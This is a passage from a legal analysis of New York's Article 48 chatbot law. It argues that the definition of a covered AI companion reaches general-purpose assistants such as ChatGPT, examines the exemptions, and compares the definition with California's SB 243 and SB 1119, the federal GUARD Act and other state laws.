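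These omissions explain much of the definition's breadth. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of state bills, warns that a definition based on conversational capability may capture general-purpose assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps "even when companionship is not their primary function". The survey does not discuss Gonzalez's bill, but the warning fits it well, because section 1800(5) defines a companion by its type of technology and its ability to converse, without distinguishing a friend from a reference tool.

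### The argument for ChatGPT

As Bot Mutiny observes, the bill does not name any covered products. Whether ChatGPT is one of them is therefore an inference from the text, which runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT composes new text with models that emulate the patterns of their training data, so it uses generative AI.
2. It is a finished product with a model as one component, so it is a system.
3. People type or speak to it in ordinary language, so it has a natural language interface.
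4. It answers what they type or say, so it provides responses to user inputs.
5. It keeps answering within a conversation and can carry information into later ones, so its responses are ongoing.
6. It adjusts its answers to the conversation and to what it has stored about the user, so its responses are adaptive.
7. Any system with these properties is a covered AI companion, because the definition contains no further condition.
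8. ChatGPT is therefore a covered AI companion.

The same reasoning applies to Claude and Gemini. An exemption would not change the conclusion, because the exemptions lift the prohibition from certain covered AI companions without removing them from the category.

"Ongoing" is the least certain word in the definition, but ChatGPT's memory is enough to establish the fifth premise. The seventh premise, that nothing further is required, is the most open to dispute. OpenAI could accept the first six and argue that the word "companion" must narrow the definition. On that view, "ongoing, adaptive responses" means the kind of responses a companion gives, which a tool that mostly explains chemistry and repairs spreadsheets does not provide.

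This argument has little support in the text. Section 1800(5) states what a covered AI companion "shall mean", and a statutory definition worded that way normally replaces the everyday sense of the words. The phrase "not limited to" also weakens the argument. OpenAI could answer that the phrase covers companions that narrowly miss one of Article 47's three conditions, such as a virtual friend without memory. That reading would give the phrase some meaning, but the court would have to supply a test of companionship that neither the January print nor the two later ones included in the definition.

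## Which assistants the exemptions release

Although ChatGPT is a covered AI companion, OpenAI could avoid the restrictions on unsafe features if an exemption in section 1801(2) applied. The exemptions release many of the tools that businesses use, but not the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because those assistants have too many purposes and can discuss too many subjects.

### Three purposes

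The signed text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lifts the prohibition when an operator makes a covered AI companion available "solely" for one of these purposes:

- customer service, which includes information about products and customers' accounts;
- "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", called the research exemption below;
- a business's internal purposes or the productivity of its employees.

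A customer service or research chatbot must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". An internal business system does not have to meet that condition.

An exemption lifts the entire prohibition, including the parts unrelated to companionship. An exempt support bot could flatter a fifteen-year-old or claim to be human without breaching Article 48. If it encouraged her to harm herself, the operator would probably lose the exemption, because the bot would have shown that it could leave its topic. The exemption for internal systems has no such safeguard, so a seventeen-year-old with a summer job gets no protection from Article 48 when she uses her employer's chatbot.

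"Solely" describes the operator's purpose in offering the chatbot, so an airline keeps the exemption even if a passenger asks its support bot for a poem. The airline would lose the exemption by promoting the bot as someone to chat with on a long flight, even if nearly every passenger used it to change a booking. The law is less clear on whether an operator may combine two exempt purposes. A software company might use one bot to answer billing questions and diagnose faults, but the condition refers to "the specified purpose" in the singular. A court would probably allow the combination, since the company could lawfully offer the same functions as two separate bots.

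### What "unable" means

A bank can keep its chatbot on the subject of accounts and cards by instructing the model to discuss nothing else, filtering out other messages, or restricting answers to approved documents. The underlying model still contains information about other subjects, and users sometimes find wording that gets past these controls. If "unable" meant that an off-topic answer had to be impossible, hardly any generative chatbot would qualify for the customer service and research exemptions.

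A more workable reading is that the finished system must reliably refuse. Article 48 regulates systems, so the bank's filters count as well as the model. But the article does not specify how reliable the refusals must be or how an operator should test them. It also gives an operator no time to fix a fault before the attorney general can sue, an omission that the Business Council of New York State criticised in an earlier version of the bill. A bank that relied on a line of instructions, and knew from its own tests that the bot would write love poems on request, would have a weak case.

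The condition also creates a problem for careful operators. Suppose a customer tells the bank's bot that he wants to die. The bank would want the bot to give him a crisis line's number, but that response is on a topic outside banking. The attorney general is very unlikely to sue over it, but the drafters could have removed the doubt with one sentence permitting emergency referrals.

### Why ChatGPT does not qualify

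The research exemption is the only one that could plausibly apply to ChatGPT as the public uses it. OpenAI could point out that people use it to write faster, look things up and fix code. But even if nine in ten conversations were of this kind, ChatGPT would not qualify, because OpenAI also offers it for other purposes and it can also discuss personal matters such as a divorce. If a student asks for help with an essay on *Macbeth* and then mentions that her best friend has stopped speaking to her, ChatGPT will respond to both.

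Article 48 does not explain who specifies the "specified purpose". OpenAI's best reply would be that the statute itself does, by naming research, and that no topic lies outside that purpose because people research football, friendship and grief. But then no research tool could fail the condition, and the drafters would have had no reason to add it. The condition has an effect only if the purpose is narrower, such as searching case law or diagnosing printer faults. In any case, comforting a lonely user or playing a pirate in a story is not research.

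This strictness fits the concern that Common Sense Media raised about children who begin with schoolwork and drift into personal subjects, because a tool restricted to its subject cannot discuss personal matters with them.

### Article 47's marketing test

Section 1700(4)(c) of Article 47 excludes a system that is "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance (New York State Senate, *Section 1700 Definitions*, 2025). Article 48 keeps exclusions for the same three purposes but changes the tests.

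| Purpose | Article 47 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | A business uses the system solely for this | The operator offers the system solely for this, and it cannot respond on other topics |
| Efficiency, research or technical assistance | The system is primarily designed and marketed for this | The operator offers the system solely for this, and it cannot respond on other topics |
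| Internal business use | A business uses the system solely for this | The operator offers the system solely for this |

The change in the middle row matters most for a general-purpose assistant. To claim Article 47's exclusion, OpenAI could collect design documents that describe ChatGPT as a productivity tool and advertisements that show people working on spreadsheets. OpenAI controls most of that evidence and could produce more by changing its advertising. Under Article 48, an investigator could defeat the claim by asking ChatGPT how to cope with loneliness and saving the answer. Advertising could still count against an operator by showing that it offers the chatbot for some other purpose, but it could not secure the exclusion for a chatbot that talks about everything.

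Article 48 borrows Article 47's definition of an AI companion but leaves out paragraph (c), which excludes research tools. The omission makes only a limited difference to ChatGPT, because AI companions are just an example of what Article 48 covers. Including the paragraph would not have excluded research tools from the general definition, but it would have let OpenAI argue by analogy that the legislature could not have meant to restrict a tool that Article 47 spares.

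The drafters left little room for that argument because they rewrote the exclusions as exemptions on stricter terms. They plainly worked from paragraph (c), since the customer service exemption repeats most of its language. One small change helps operators, though. Article 47 refers to products provided by "such entity", meaning the business that uses the system, while Article 48 refers to those of "a business entity". A shopping assistant that compares several retailers' laptops therefore has a better claim to Article 48's exemption than to Article 47's exclusion, if it cannot discuss anything else.

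### How the exemptions changed

The January version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), exempted only customer service and internal use, so a research tool that searched only case law was not exempt. That version already included the word "solely" but not the condition about other topics.

Print A, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), made the customer service exemption harder to meet by adding the condition about other topics and requiring that the chatbot's outputs be "limited to direct responses to user prompts". A shop might have lost the exemption if its bot started a conversation to announce that a parcel was late. The New York State Assembly's corresponding text, *A. 10379--B* (2026), had identical exemptions.

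The research exemption first appeared in print B, three days before the Senate voted. Print B also dropped the requirement of direct responses. The drafters may have been responding to the Business Council's complaint about coding and research tools. If so, the concession was limited, because many of those tools will also discuss other things. In its letter of 4 June, CCIA warned that the bill could cover support bots and productivity tools, but it did not mention that the latest print exempted both if they kept to their purpose.

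Print B also weakened the exemption for public bodies' internal systems. The January print and print A had exempted the internal systems of a "partnership, corporation, or state or local government agency". Print B refers only to a "business entity", the term in Article 47, which would not ordinarily include a state agency. The drafters may have omitted agencies by accident when they copied Article 47's wording.

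The loss probably matters little when an agency runs its own chatbot. The definition of "operator" covers persons, associations, firms and business entities, so an agency may not be an operator. If it is one, its staff are probably its agents while they work, and the definition of "covered user" excludes an operator's agents. The loss matters more when a company provides the chatbot directly to public employees. A clerk at the motor vehicles department is not an agent of OpenAI, so OpenAI might have to check her age before giving her the restricted features, while a clerk at an insurance firm could use the same product for work without a check.

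### Twelve products

Since Bot Mutiny found no ruling or regulation that names a covered product, the verdicts in the table are interpretations of the text. "Restricted" means the operator may not provide the unsafe features to minors or to users whose age it has not checked.

| Product | Does it fit the definition? | Does an exemption apply? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | No. OpenAI offers it for many purposes and it answers on almost any topic | Restricted |
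| Character.AI | Yes | No. Talking with characters is not an exempt purpose | Restricted |
| Coding assistant that will also chat | Yes | No. Technical assistance is exempt, but the assistant can leave that topic | Restricted |
| Homework tutor limited to algebra | Yes | Only if tutoring counts as research or technical assistance | **Uncertain**, probably restricted |
| Bank's support bot | Yes, if a model writes the replies | Yes, if it reliably refuses other topics | Exempt, but **uncertain** if its controls are weak |
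| Employer's assistant | Yes | Yes, on any topic | Exempt for a business, **uncertain** for a public agency |
| AI answers in a search engine | Probably not for a single summary, yes if users can ask follow-up questions | Probably not, because people search for everything | **Uncertain**, but the conversational kind is probably restricted |
| Voice assistant | Yes, if a model writes the replies | No, if it answers general questions | Restricted if generative |
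| Game character | Yes, if a model writes its side of a conversation | No. Entertainment is not an exempt purpose | Restricted if generative |
| Talking toy | Yes, if it can hold a generated conversation | No. Play is not an exempt purpose | Restricted if it converses |
| App built on a licensed model | Yes, if users converse with it | Depends on the app's purpose and controls | **Uncertain** without those details |
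| Open-weight model run at home | Yes, once someone adds a chat program | No exemption for private use | **Uncertain**, probably not restricted for someone who runs it alone |

The algebra tutor is the hardest case. It meets the condition about other topics, but Article 48 has no exemption for education. The Business Council raised this in May, citing a school district's reading assistant and a charity's language lessons. The drafters then added an exemption for research and technical assistance but did not mention teaching. "Technical assistance" usually means help getting equipment or software to work, and a student practising quadratic equations is not doing research.

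The tutoring company could argue that its product is an "efficiency improvement" because students learn faster with it, but almost any useful product saves somebody time. The tutor is probably restricted. A tool that only finds sources for history essays has a much better claim to the exemption, even if the same students use it. Brinsa reported that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, has warned that companies may limit both tutoring and coding tools.

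A coding assistant could qualify if its developer blocked everything except programming, but programming is hard to separate from other subjects. Someone writing tax software needs to ask about tax, and someone building an app for anxious teenagers may ask the assistant to draft comforting messages. Under a sensible reading, these requests would count as part of the technical task. The developer would then have to build a filter that can distinguish requests for comforting messages to use in an app from programmers' requests for comfort for themselves.

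Search engines have a stronger claim to the research exemption than ChatGPT does, since their main purpose is finding information. A summary that appears above the results and accepts no reply probably isn't "ongoing" anyway. A search engine that lets users continue the search as a conversation looks much more like a general-purpose assistant, because a teenager can ask it why her boyfriend is ignoring her and then what she should text him.

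A speaker that composes its answers with a model is generative, unlike older voice assistants that match a command to a stored reply. According to Citizen Portal's AI-written summary of the Assembly debate, Bores used the example of user accounts to explain that what matters is who is talking to the device, not who set it up. If that is right, a parent's account does not establish the age of a child who talks to the speaker.

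New York's exemptions leave little room for harmless products, such as a blacksmith in a fantasy game who can discuss only swords and dragons, in dialogue that a model writes as the player talks to him. Davis Polk notes that California exempts game characters confined to the game's subject matter, with some exceptions. New York does not, and its list of unsafe features includes outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a fictional character who is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". The blacksmith therefore could not present himself as a living person when talking to minors.

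City & State (2026) reported in June that the legislature had passed a separate bill in the same session, a five-year moratorium on selling children's toys that contain chatbots. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys*, the text of that bill, defines a chatbot toy as one that contains an AI companion under Article 47's definition, including its exclusions. A talking bear that answers questions about dinosaurs but remembers nothing and never asks about feelings would fall outside the toy bill, though it would still be a covered AI companion under Article 48.

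Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the toy bill, which uses Article 47's definition, and in the same session was one of the sponsors of Gonzalez's bill, which uses the wider definition in Article 48. The legislature could have used Article 47's definition for chatbots too, which makes it harder to argue that the wider wording was an oversight.

### Apps built on another company's model

When an operator licenses its model from a large laboratory, whether an exemption applies depends on the product users receive. A law publisher could use a licensed model in a tool confined to court decisions and rely on the research exemption. A fitness company could use the same model for a coach that discusses sleep, stress and motivation. No exemption fits that coach, even if it discusses only wellness, and CCIA named wellness apps among the products at risk.

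The drafting history makes it less likely that the laboratory is an operator as well as the company that offers the app. In the January print and print A, an operator was anyone who "directly or indirectly, provides or makes available" a chatbot, which could easily describe a supplier. Print B kept only "provides". Most of its new definition comes from Article 47, which also covers a business that "operates for" an AI companion's user, but print B omits those words.

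The Business Council had also objected that counting developers as responsible parties made suppliers liable for decisions they could not control, and print B no longer counts developers. After those changes, it would be hard to argue that a laboratory becomes an operator merely by answering requests from another company's app.

A laboratory is at greater risk of counting as an "operator" if it hosts the whole chatbot and designs the chat window, while a tutoring firm adds only a logo. The attorney general could then reasonably say that both provide the system to the student. The definition of "operator" also includes a business's affiliates, so a laboratory in the same corporate group as the app's owner cannot rely on being a separate company.

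Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are harder to classify because there may be no company between the model and the user. A developer that publishes only the weights has supplied a component, not a finished system. Someone who downloads the weights and is the only person to chat with the model is probably not restricted. If she counts as an operator, the prohibition has no covered user to protect, because the definition of that term excludes a user who is "acting as an operator".

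The result changes if she sets the model up for her twelve-year-old son. She is then a person who provides a covered AI companion to a user, and she knows he is a minor. Article 48 has no exemption for families, so read literally, it forbids her to give him a chatbot that flatters him. The attorney general seems unlikely to sue her. A company that distributes a ready-made chat program with open weights inside it is a more realistic target, since it supplies the finished system. The company may not know who is using the program, because the conversations never leave the user's computer, and it would have to build any age check into the program.

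## How California and other lawmakers define companion chatbots

New York's definition of a covered AI companion is broader than California's definition of a companion chatbot because only California's requires that a system be able to meet a user's social needs. Both laws probably cover ChatGPT, although the argument for coverage is longer and less certain under California's.

The comparison would have come out differently in 2025, when New York had only Article 47 and its narrower definition.

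### California's Senate Bill 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which Senator Steve Padilla wrote, on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with the following properties:

- it has "a natural language interface";
- it gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs";
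- it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs";
- the ways it can meet those needs include "exhibiting anthropomorphic features", meaning human-like ones, and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

The first two properties are close to New York's wording, except that California requires "human-like" responses and New York requires "ongoing" ones. The other two have no counterpart in Article 48. Suppose a cooking website offers a chatbot that will discuss ingredients and substitutions for as long as the user likes. It is a covered AI companion in New York because it gives ongoing, adaptive responses, but it is probably not a companion chatbot in California because it doesn't seem to meet a social need.

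The phrase "including by" leaves some doubt about whether the last property is required. It could introduce two requirements, which would exclude a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations, or two examples of how a chatbot might meet social needs, in which case such a chatbot could still qualify. Lawyers have mostly treated a sustained relationship as a requirement. JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, a legal update for companies, describes chatbots as outside the law if they do not sustain a relationship across interactions.

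California's definition is wider than New York's in one respect, because it does not require generative AI. A virtual friend that uses AI to choose among human-written lines could be a companion chatbot in California, but New York would cover it only if it met Article 47's three conditions. This difference is small in practice because a chatbot that converses well enough to meet social needs will usually generate its replies.

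SB 243 excludes three kinds of bot from the definition:

- a bot that people use only for customer service, a company's operations, internal research, technical help, or productivity and analysis tied to source material;
- a video game bot that can reply only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant, provided that it does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce outputs likely to stir the user's emotions.

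The first exclusion overlaps with New York's exemptions but is easier to satisfy. To be exempt in New York, a bank's support bot must be unable to discuss other topics, while California sets such a condition only for games. California's wording is still hard to apply, because "used only for" seems to depend on what people do with the bot. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that one chatbot may handle customer support and also answer general questions, and that many bills leave unclear when it stops being a customer service tool. The exclusion does not cover ChatGPT on any reading, since people use it for far more than work.

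### Whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what a system is "capable of," whatever its maker intended. OpenAI may have built ChatGPT to answer questions, but ChatGPT can also keep a lonely user company and, with its memory switched on, return to the user's troubles the following week. Those capabilities may be enough for it to meet the definition.

In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) say that a system can fit the definition even if companionship is not its purpose, as long as it can recall a user's past interactions and meet her social needs when prompted. They conclude that the definition is likely to cover "some general purpose chatbots" as well as apps sold as companions.

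*SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots" because many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter their users. The bill it analyzes came after SB 243 and uses the same definition. The analysis also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has likened ChatGPT to the sentient AI in the film *Her* and announced that it can "act like a friend". These remarks come close to describing the capability that SB 243 requires.

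Other readers have described a narrower category. The JD Supra update refers to chatbots "designed to engage users" in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. Two weeks before the privacy committee's hearing, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026) described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" to provide emotional support and simulate relationships.

The statutory definition mentions neither design nor marketing, so both descriptions add a condition to it. The judiciary committee's phrase comes from the opening of a synopsis and may be only a loose introduction. The privacy committee's reading is more useful because the committee addressed ChatGPT by name and gave reasons. Still, both committees wrote in 2026, so their analyses are weak evidence of what legislators meant when they passed SB 243 in 2025.

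In a California court, OpenAI could credibly argue that giving sensible advice to a lonely person is different from meeting her "social needs", a term the law does not define. It could also argue that ChatGPT stores facts about its users but does not sustain a relationship with them. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), the Future of Privacy Forum expected this sort of uncertainty to continue, particularly for general-purpose products.

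A court would probably need evidence to decide these points, such as conversation records or testimony from psychologists. In New York, the attorney general could establish that ChatGPT fits the definition by showing how it works. Much of the difference between the two laws is in how certain it is that each one covers ChatGPT.

The definitions also differ in how a company could avoid them. If OpenAI removed ChatGPT's memory and made its tone impersonal, it would have a good case that the product was no longer a companion chatbot under California's definition. New York's definition would still cover the product on the more likely reading of "ongoing" and "adaptive".

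### The 2026 law

California's second chatbot law is Senate Bill 1119, also by Padilla, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Its official short name is Adam's Law, and it is Chapter 190 of the year's statutes. IAPP has called it Senate Bill 3001, probably confusing it with a Hawaii bill of that number. The enacted text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), is headed Senate Bill No. 1119.

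The law's entire definition is a cross-reference: "'Companion chatbot' has the meaning defined in Section 22601." That section contains SB 243's definition, so the full 2025 test applies again, along with all three exclusions.

New York's definition is therefore broader than those in both Californian laws. Adam's Law is slightly narrower in practice than SB 243 because it exempts colleges and universities that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, and organisations that offer one exclusively to their own personnel for work. New York has a comparable exemption for business use but none for a university's tutoring chatbot, whose users might include a seventeen-year-old first-year student.

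The origin of Adam's Law strengthens the case that California's definition includes ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that legislators named the law after Adam Raine. If ChatGPT were not a companion chatbot, the law would not apply to the product he used. The legislature also kept the definition unchanged after the privacy committee wrote in its analysis that ChatGPT could fall within it.

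OpenAI supported the bill and said that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI seems to expect that it will have to comply, though a company could also praise a law that does not bind it.

#### From veto to compromise

Adam's Law grew out of a stricter bill that failed, Assembly Bill 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. That bill would have prohibited companies from making a companion chatbot available to minors if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, when he signed SB 243. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he warned that its broad prohibitions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on these products for minors.

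The way generative models work helps explain his concern. A developer can make harmful replies rare, but can seldom show that no sequence of messages would produce one. A law that bans any chatbot "foreseeably capable" of such a reply could therefore keep minors from using products that almost never produce one.

Common Sense Media, which also campaigned for Article 48, sponsored AB 1064. Early in 2026 it joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety advocates and civil society groups objected that such rules were better left to the legislature, and the two dropped the measure. Padilla's bill and a parallel Assembly bill then built on the measure's framework.

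Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version of Padilla's bill unless legislators amended it, mainly because they considered its obligations too prescriptive. The final law changed the required independent audits from every year to every two years and revised many other duties, but it kept the same definition of a companion chatbot.

#### What Adam's Law requires

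From 1 January 2027, California requires an operator either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong observe that many other states' laws apply such protections only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. New York, like California, restricts what an operator may offer to users whose age it has not checked. An operator that determines users' ages and then excludes children is exempt from nearly all of the California law's other requirements.

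Most of the remaining duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must carry out a risk assessment. The assessment has to summarise any evaluation of four kinds of harm to children:

- physical or financial harm;
- severe psychological or emotional harm;
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

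The operator must explain how it evaluated these harms, including which public benchmarks and research it consulted, and take reasonable measures against the risks it identifies. It must set defaults for children that only a parent can change. The chatbot may not send push notifications, and it may carry conversations over into later ones only for users sixteen and over, within limits. A child may use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

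Another provision requires "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour. Several resemble New York's unsafe features, such as claims to be human, encouragement to hide use from parents, and flattery.

An outside auditor must check whether the operator has complied. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect.

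Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation of the main safety duties can also sue, which Article 48 does not allow.

These duties make the old dispute about "capable of" more consequential. Under SB 243, an operator that wrongly assumed the definition didn't cover it might have failed to publish a suicide-prevention protocol or post some notices, and an injured user could have sued for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, the same mistake could leave a company without the required risk assessments, parental controls, time limits or audits. A cautious company that operates a general-purpose assistant will probably comply without waiting for a court to interpret "social needs".

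### The GUARD Act's two tiers

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is the lead sponsor of the Guidelines for User Age-Verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act. The bill takes a different approach to scope by regulating "AI chatbots" and "AI companions" separately. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* describes the two sets of duties.

The first category covers any system whose answers the developers have not "fully predetermined", which includes ChatGPT and almost any other product that writes its own replies. These chatbots must tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

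The second category, AI companions, is narrower but more tightly restricted. Companies may not let minors use these systems at all and must verify users' ages to enforce the ban. Violations could bring fines of up to $100,000 each. The Future of Privacy Forum classifies the definition as intent-based because it depends on whether a company designed or marketed a system to simulate companionship or an emotional relationship.

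Under this design, ChatGPT would clearly be an AI chatbot, but whether it is also an AI companion would be debatable. OpenAI could point to ChatGPT's uses other than companionship, while its opponents could cite Altman's remark that it can act like a friend. If the opponents prevailed, some teenagers would lose access to ChatGPT entirely. Under Article 48, they keep access to a restricted version whether or not ChatGPT counts as a companion.

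Critics doubt that companies would distinguish between the tiers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that companies facing large fines "won't parse small distinctions" and would block minors from useful tools too. Other civil liberties groups warned that children could lose help with homework. These predictions are plausible for products near the boundary, such as a tutor with a name and a cheerful personality, but less so for a plain search tool, whose operator could comply with the first tier by adding a notice.

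The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, but it has not become law. Congress has several competing proposals:

- The Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act would set a federal standard with disclosures, breaks after three hours of continuous use and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It forms part of a House package called the KIDS Act.
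- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a bill text dated June, covers publicly accessible AI with "the primary purpose of simulating human conversation".

In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on children's online safety, some of them about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that this set up a clash with a package the House had already passed, which several senators had called "toothless". In Roll Call's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Mollenkamp (2026) reported that by 17 November senators were hoping to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill. It is uncertain whether the GUARD Act will be among them.

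### Other states' choices

State legislators have written many more definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, up from 98 in 34 states in March. Most have not passed. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), the DLA Piper lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson compare the twelve companion bot laws enacted by 1 September. They wrote before Hochul signed Article 48, so the only New York law they cover is Article 47.

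They found that most of the twelve laws cover only bots that have human-like features and sustain relationships across multiple interactions. Oregon's and Hawaii's laws are among these, but they differ in other ways.

Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business tools or other narrow functions. This omission matters less than it would in New York, where Article 48's definition includes support bots. A definition that requires human-like features and a lasting relationship already excludes most of them.

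Oregon uses a relationship-based definition that covers fewer products, but it places heavier obligations on them. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred her to a helpline, the operator must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's survey, the Oregon bill, SB 1546, also allowed private lawsuits and restricted features that foster emotional dependence.

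Eichen and Leong's IAPP article *Chatbot laws* (2026) identifies the Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska laws as the broadest of the state laws. Each covers conversational AI that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation, even if it was not designed as a companion. Tobey and colleagues also put Connecticut in this group, but Eichen and Leong do not, so the breadth of Connecticut's definition is less clear.

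Even this wording may be narrower than New York's. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT primarily provides information and that conversation is only the way it does so. A regulator could reply that ChatGPT simulates a conversation from the first message to the last. The regulator probably has the better argument, since the definition would otherwise exclude most of the public chatbots it seems to describe. But OpenAI could at least base an argument on the word "primarily." Article 48 has no such word and does not require a system to be open to the public.

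Connecticut's prohibition also uses the idea behind AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed. Companies may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of specified harmful interactions. According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's list of those interactions is broader than the other states' lists. The phrase "capable of" therefore helps determine whether a company may offer a bot to minors in Connecticut, but only whether the law applies in California.

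### The tests side by side

The Future of Privacy Forum sorts definitions of companion chatbots into three models. Its examples are SB 243 for definitions based on a system's capabilities, Article 47 for those based on its behaviour, and the GUARD Act for those based on its maker's intent. Article 48 does not fit any of the models well, because all three require some sign of companionship and it does not.

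The table sets out what each definition requires. The entries on ChatGPT are interpretations, because no court has ruled on the point.

| Law or bill | Purpose | Capability | Human-like manner | Relationship over time | Main exclusions | Does it cover ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 48 | No test | Ongoing, adaptive responses | Not required | Probably not required | Customer service and research tools that keep to their topic, internal business systems | Yes |
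| New York, Article 47 | Designed to simulate a relationship | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Human or human-like relationship | Required | Customer service, research and internal business tools | Arguable |
| California, SB 243 | No test | Can meet social needs | Required | Probably required | Work and customer service tools, some game bots and speakers | Probably |
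| California, SB 1119 | No test | Same as SB 243 | Required | Probably required | Same as SB 243, plus some university and workplace chatbots | Probably |
| Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Primarily simulates human conversation | Conversation | Simulated conversation is enough | Not required | Business tools and other narrow functions | Probably |
| Oregon and Hawaii | Varies | Varies | Required | Required | Business tools and narrow functions in Oregon, none in Hawaii | Arguable |
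| GUARD Act, AI chatbot | No test | Answers not fully predetermined | Not required | Not required | Systems with fully predetermined answers | Yes |
| GUARD Act, AI companion | Designed or marketed to simulate companionship | Depends on purpose | Depends on purpose | Depends on purpose | Chatbots without that purpose | Arguable |

The GUARD Act's first tier is the only other definition in the table that covers ChatGPT as plainly as Article 48 does, and its duties are light. A company whose chatbot teaches Spanish through conversation, for example, would have to make the chatbot say that it is not human and has no professional credentials. If the definition covers a few harmless products, it burdens their operators very little.

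Article 48 places more requirements on the same Spanish tutor. Unless its operator checks ages and finds that a pupil is an adult, the tutor may not flatter her, offer personal opinions or imply that it has a professional relationship with her. Each violation could cost up to $25,000, so a mistake about whether the law applies is much more costly in New York. In California, the tutor might fall outside the law if it retains nothing between lessons and discusses only Spanish.

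Colorado falls between these positions. Its definition is broad, but the state requires "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate emotional dependence and "technically feasible measures" against certain sexual content. In August the state's attorney general proposed rules that would consider how well an operator tests and monitors its chatbot and corrects problems. An operator whose chatbot produces one bad reply could defend itself by showing it had taken sensible precautions.

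Article 48 has no general defence of that kind. The difference is clearest for flattery. California requires reasonable measures against praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context", while the New York State Senate's text prohibits outputs that engage in "flattery or sycophancy" and sets no threshold. A court or the attorney general may apply the prohibition less strictly, but an operator cannot count on that.

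California's law is still stricter in other ways. New York requires no risk assessments or audits. It also sets no limit on how long a minor may chat, though it bars ChatGPT from complimenting a fifteen-year-old too warmly or bringing up troubles she described the week before. In California, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, a fifteen-year-old will have to stop after two hours a day from July 2027 unless a parent changes the setting.

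## What coverage requires of a general-purpose assistant

From 1 January 2027, OpenAI must establish that New York users of ChatGPT are adults before giving them any of the twelve unsafe AI companion features. OpenAI already tries to prevent some of these features, such as encouragement of suicide. Others are part of how a friendly assistant talks. Article 48 may restrict ChatGPT when it praises a draft, recommends one opening over another or remembers what a user told it last week.

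### The twelve features

Section 1800(8) lists the features in paragraphs (a) to (l), in no obvious order. The table sorts these paragraphs into five groups, using the New York State Senate's text.

| Group | What the paragraphs restrict | Effect on an assistant's ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug and alcohol abuse (i); encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help (j); sexually explicit material (l) | Small |
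| Simulated personhood or relationship | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions (a); implying a personal or professional relationship or an authority role (b); unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions (e); deceiving minors about its mechanical nature (g); similar features that the attorney general adds by regulation (h) | Frequent, through courtesy and role-play |
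| Flattery and opinion | Personal opinions and emotional appeals (c); flattery or sycophancy (d) | Very frequent |
| Memory | Using older information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters (f) | Frequent if memory is on |
| Engagement | Outputs that put user engagement ahead of safety guardrails (k) | Small |

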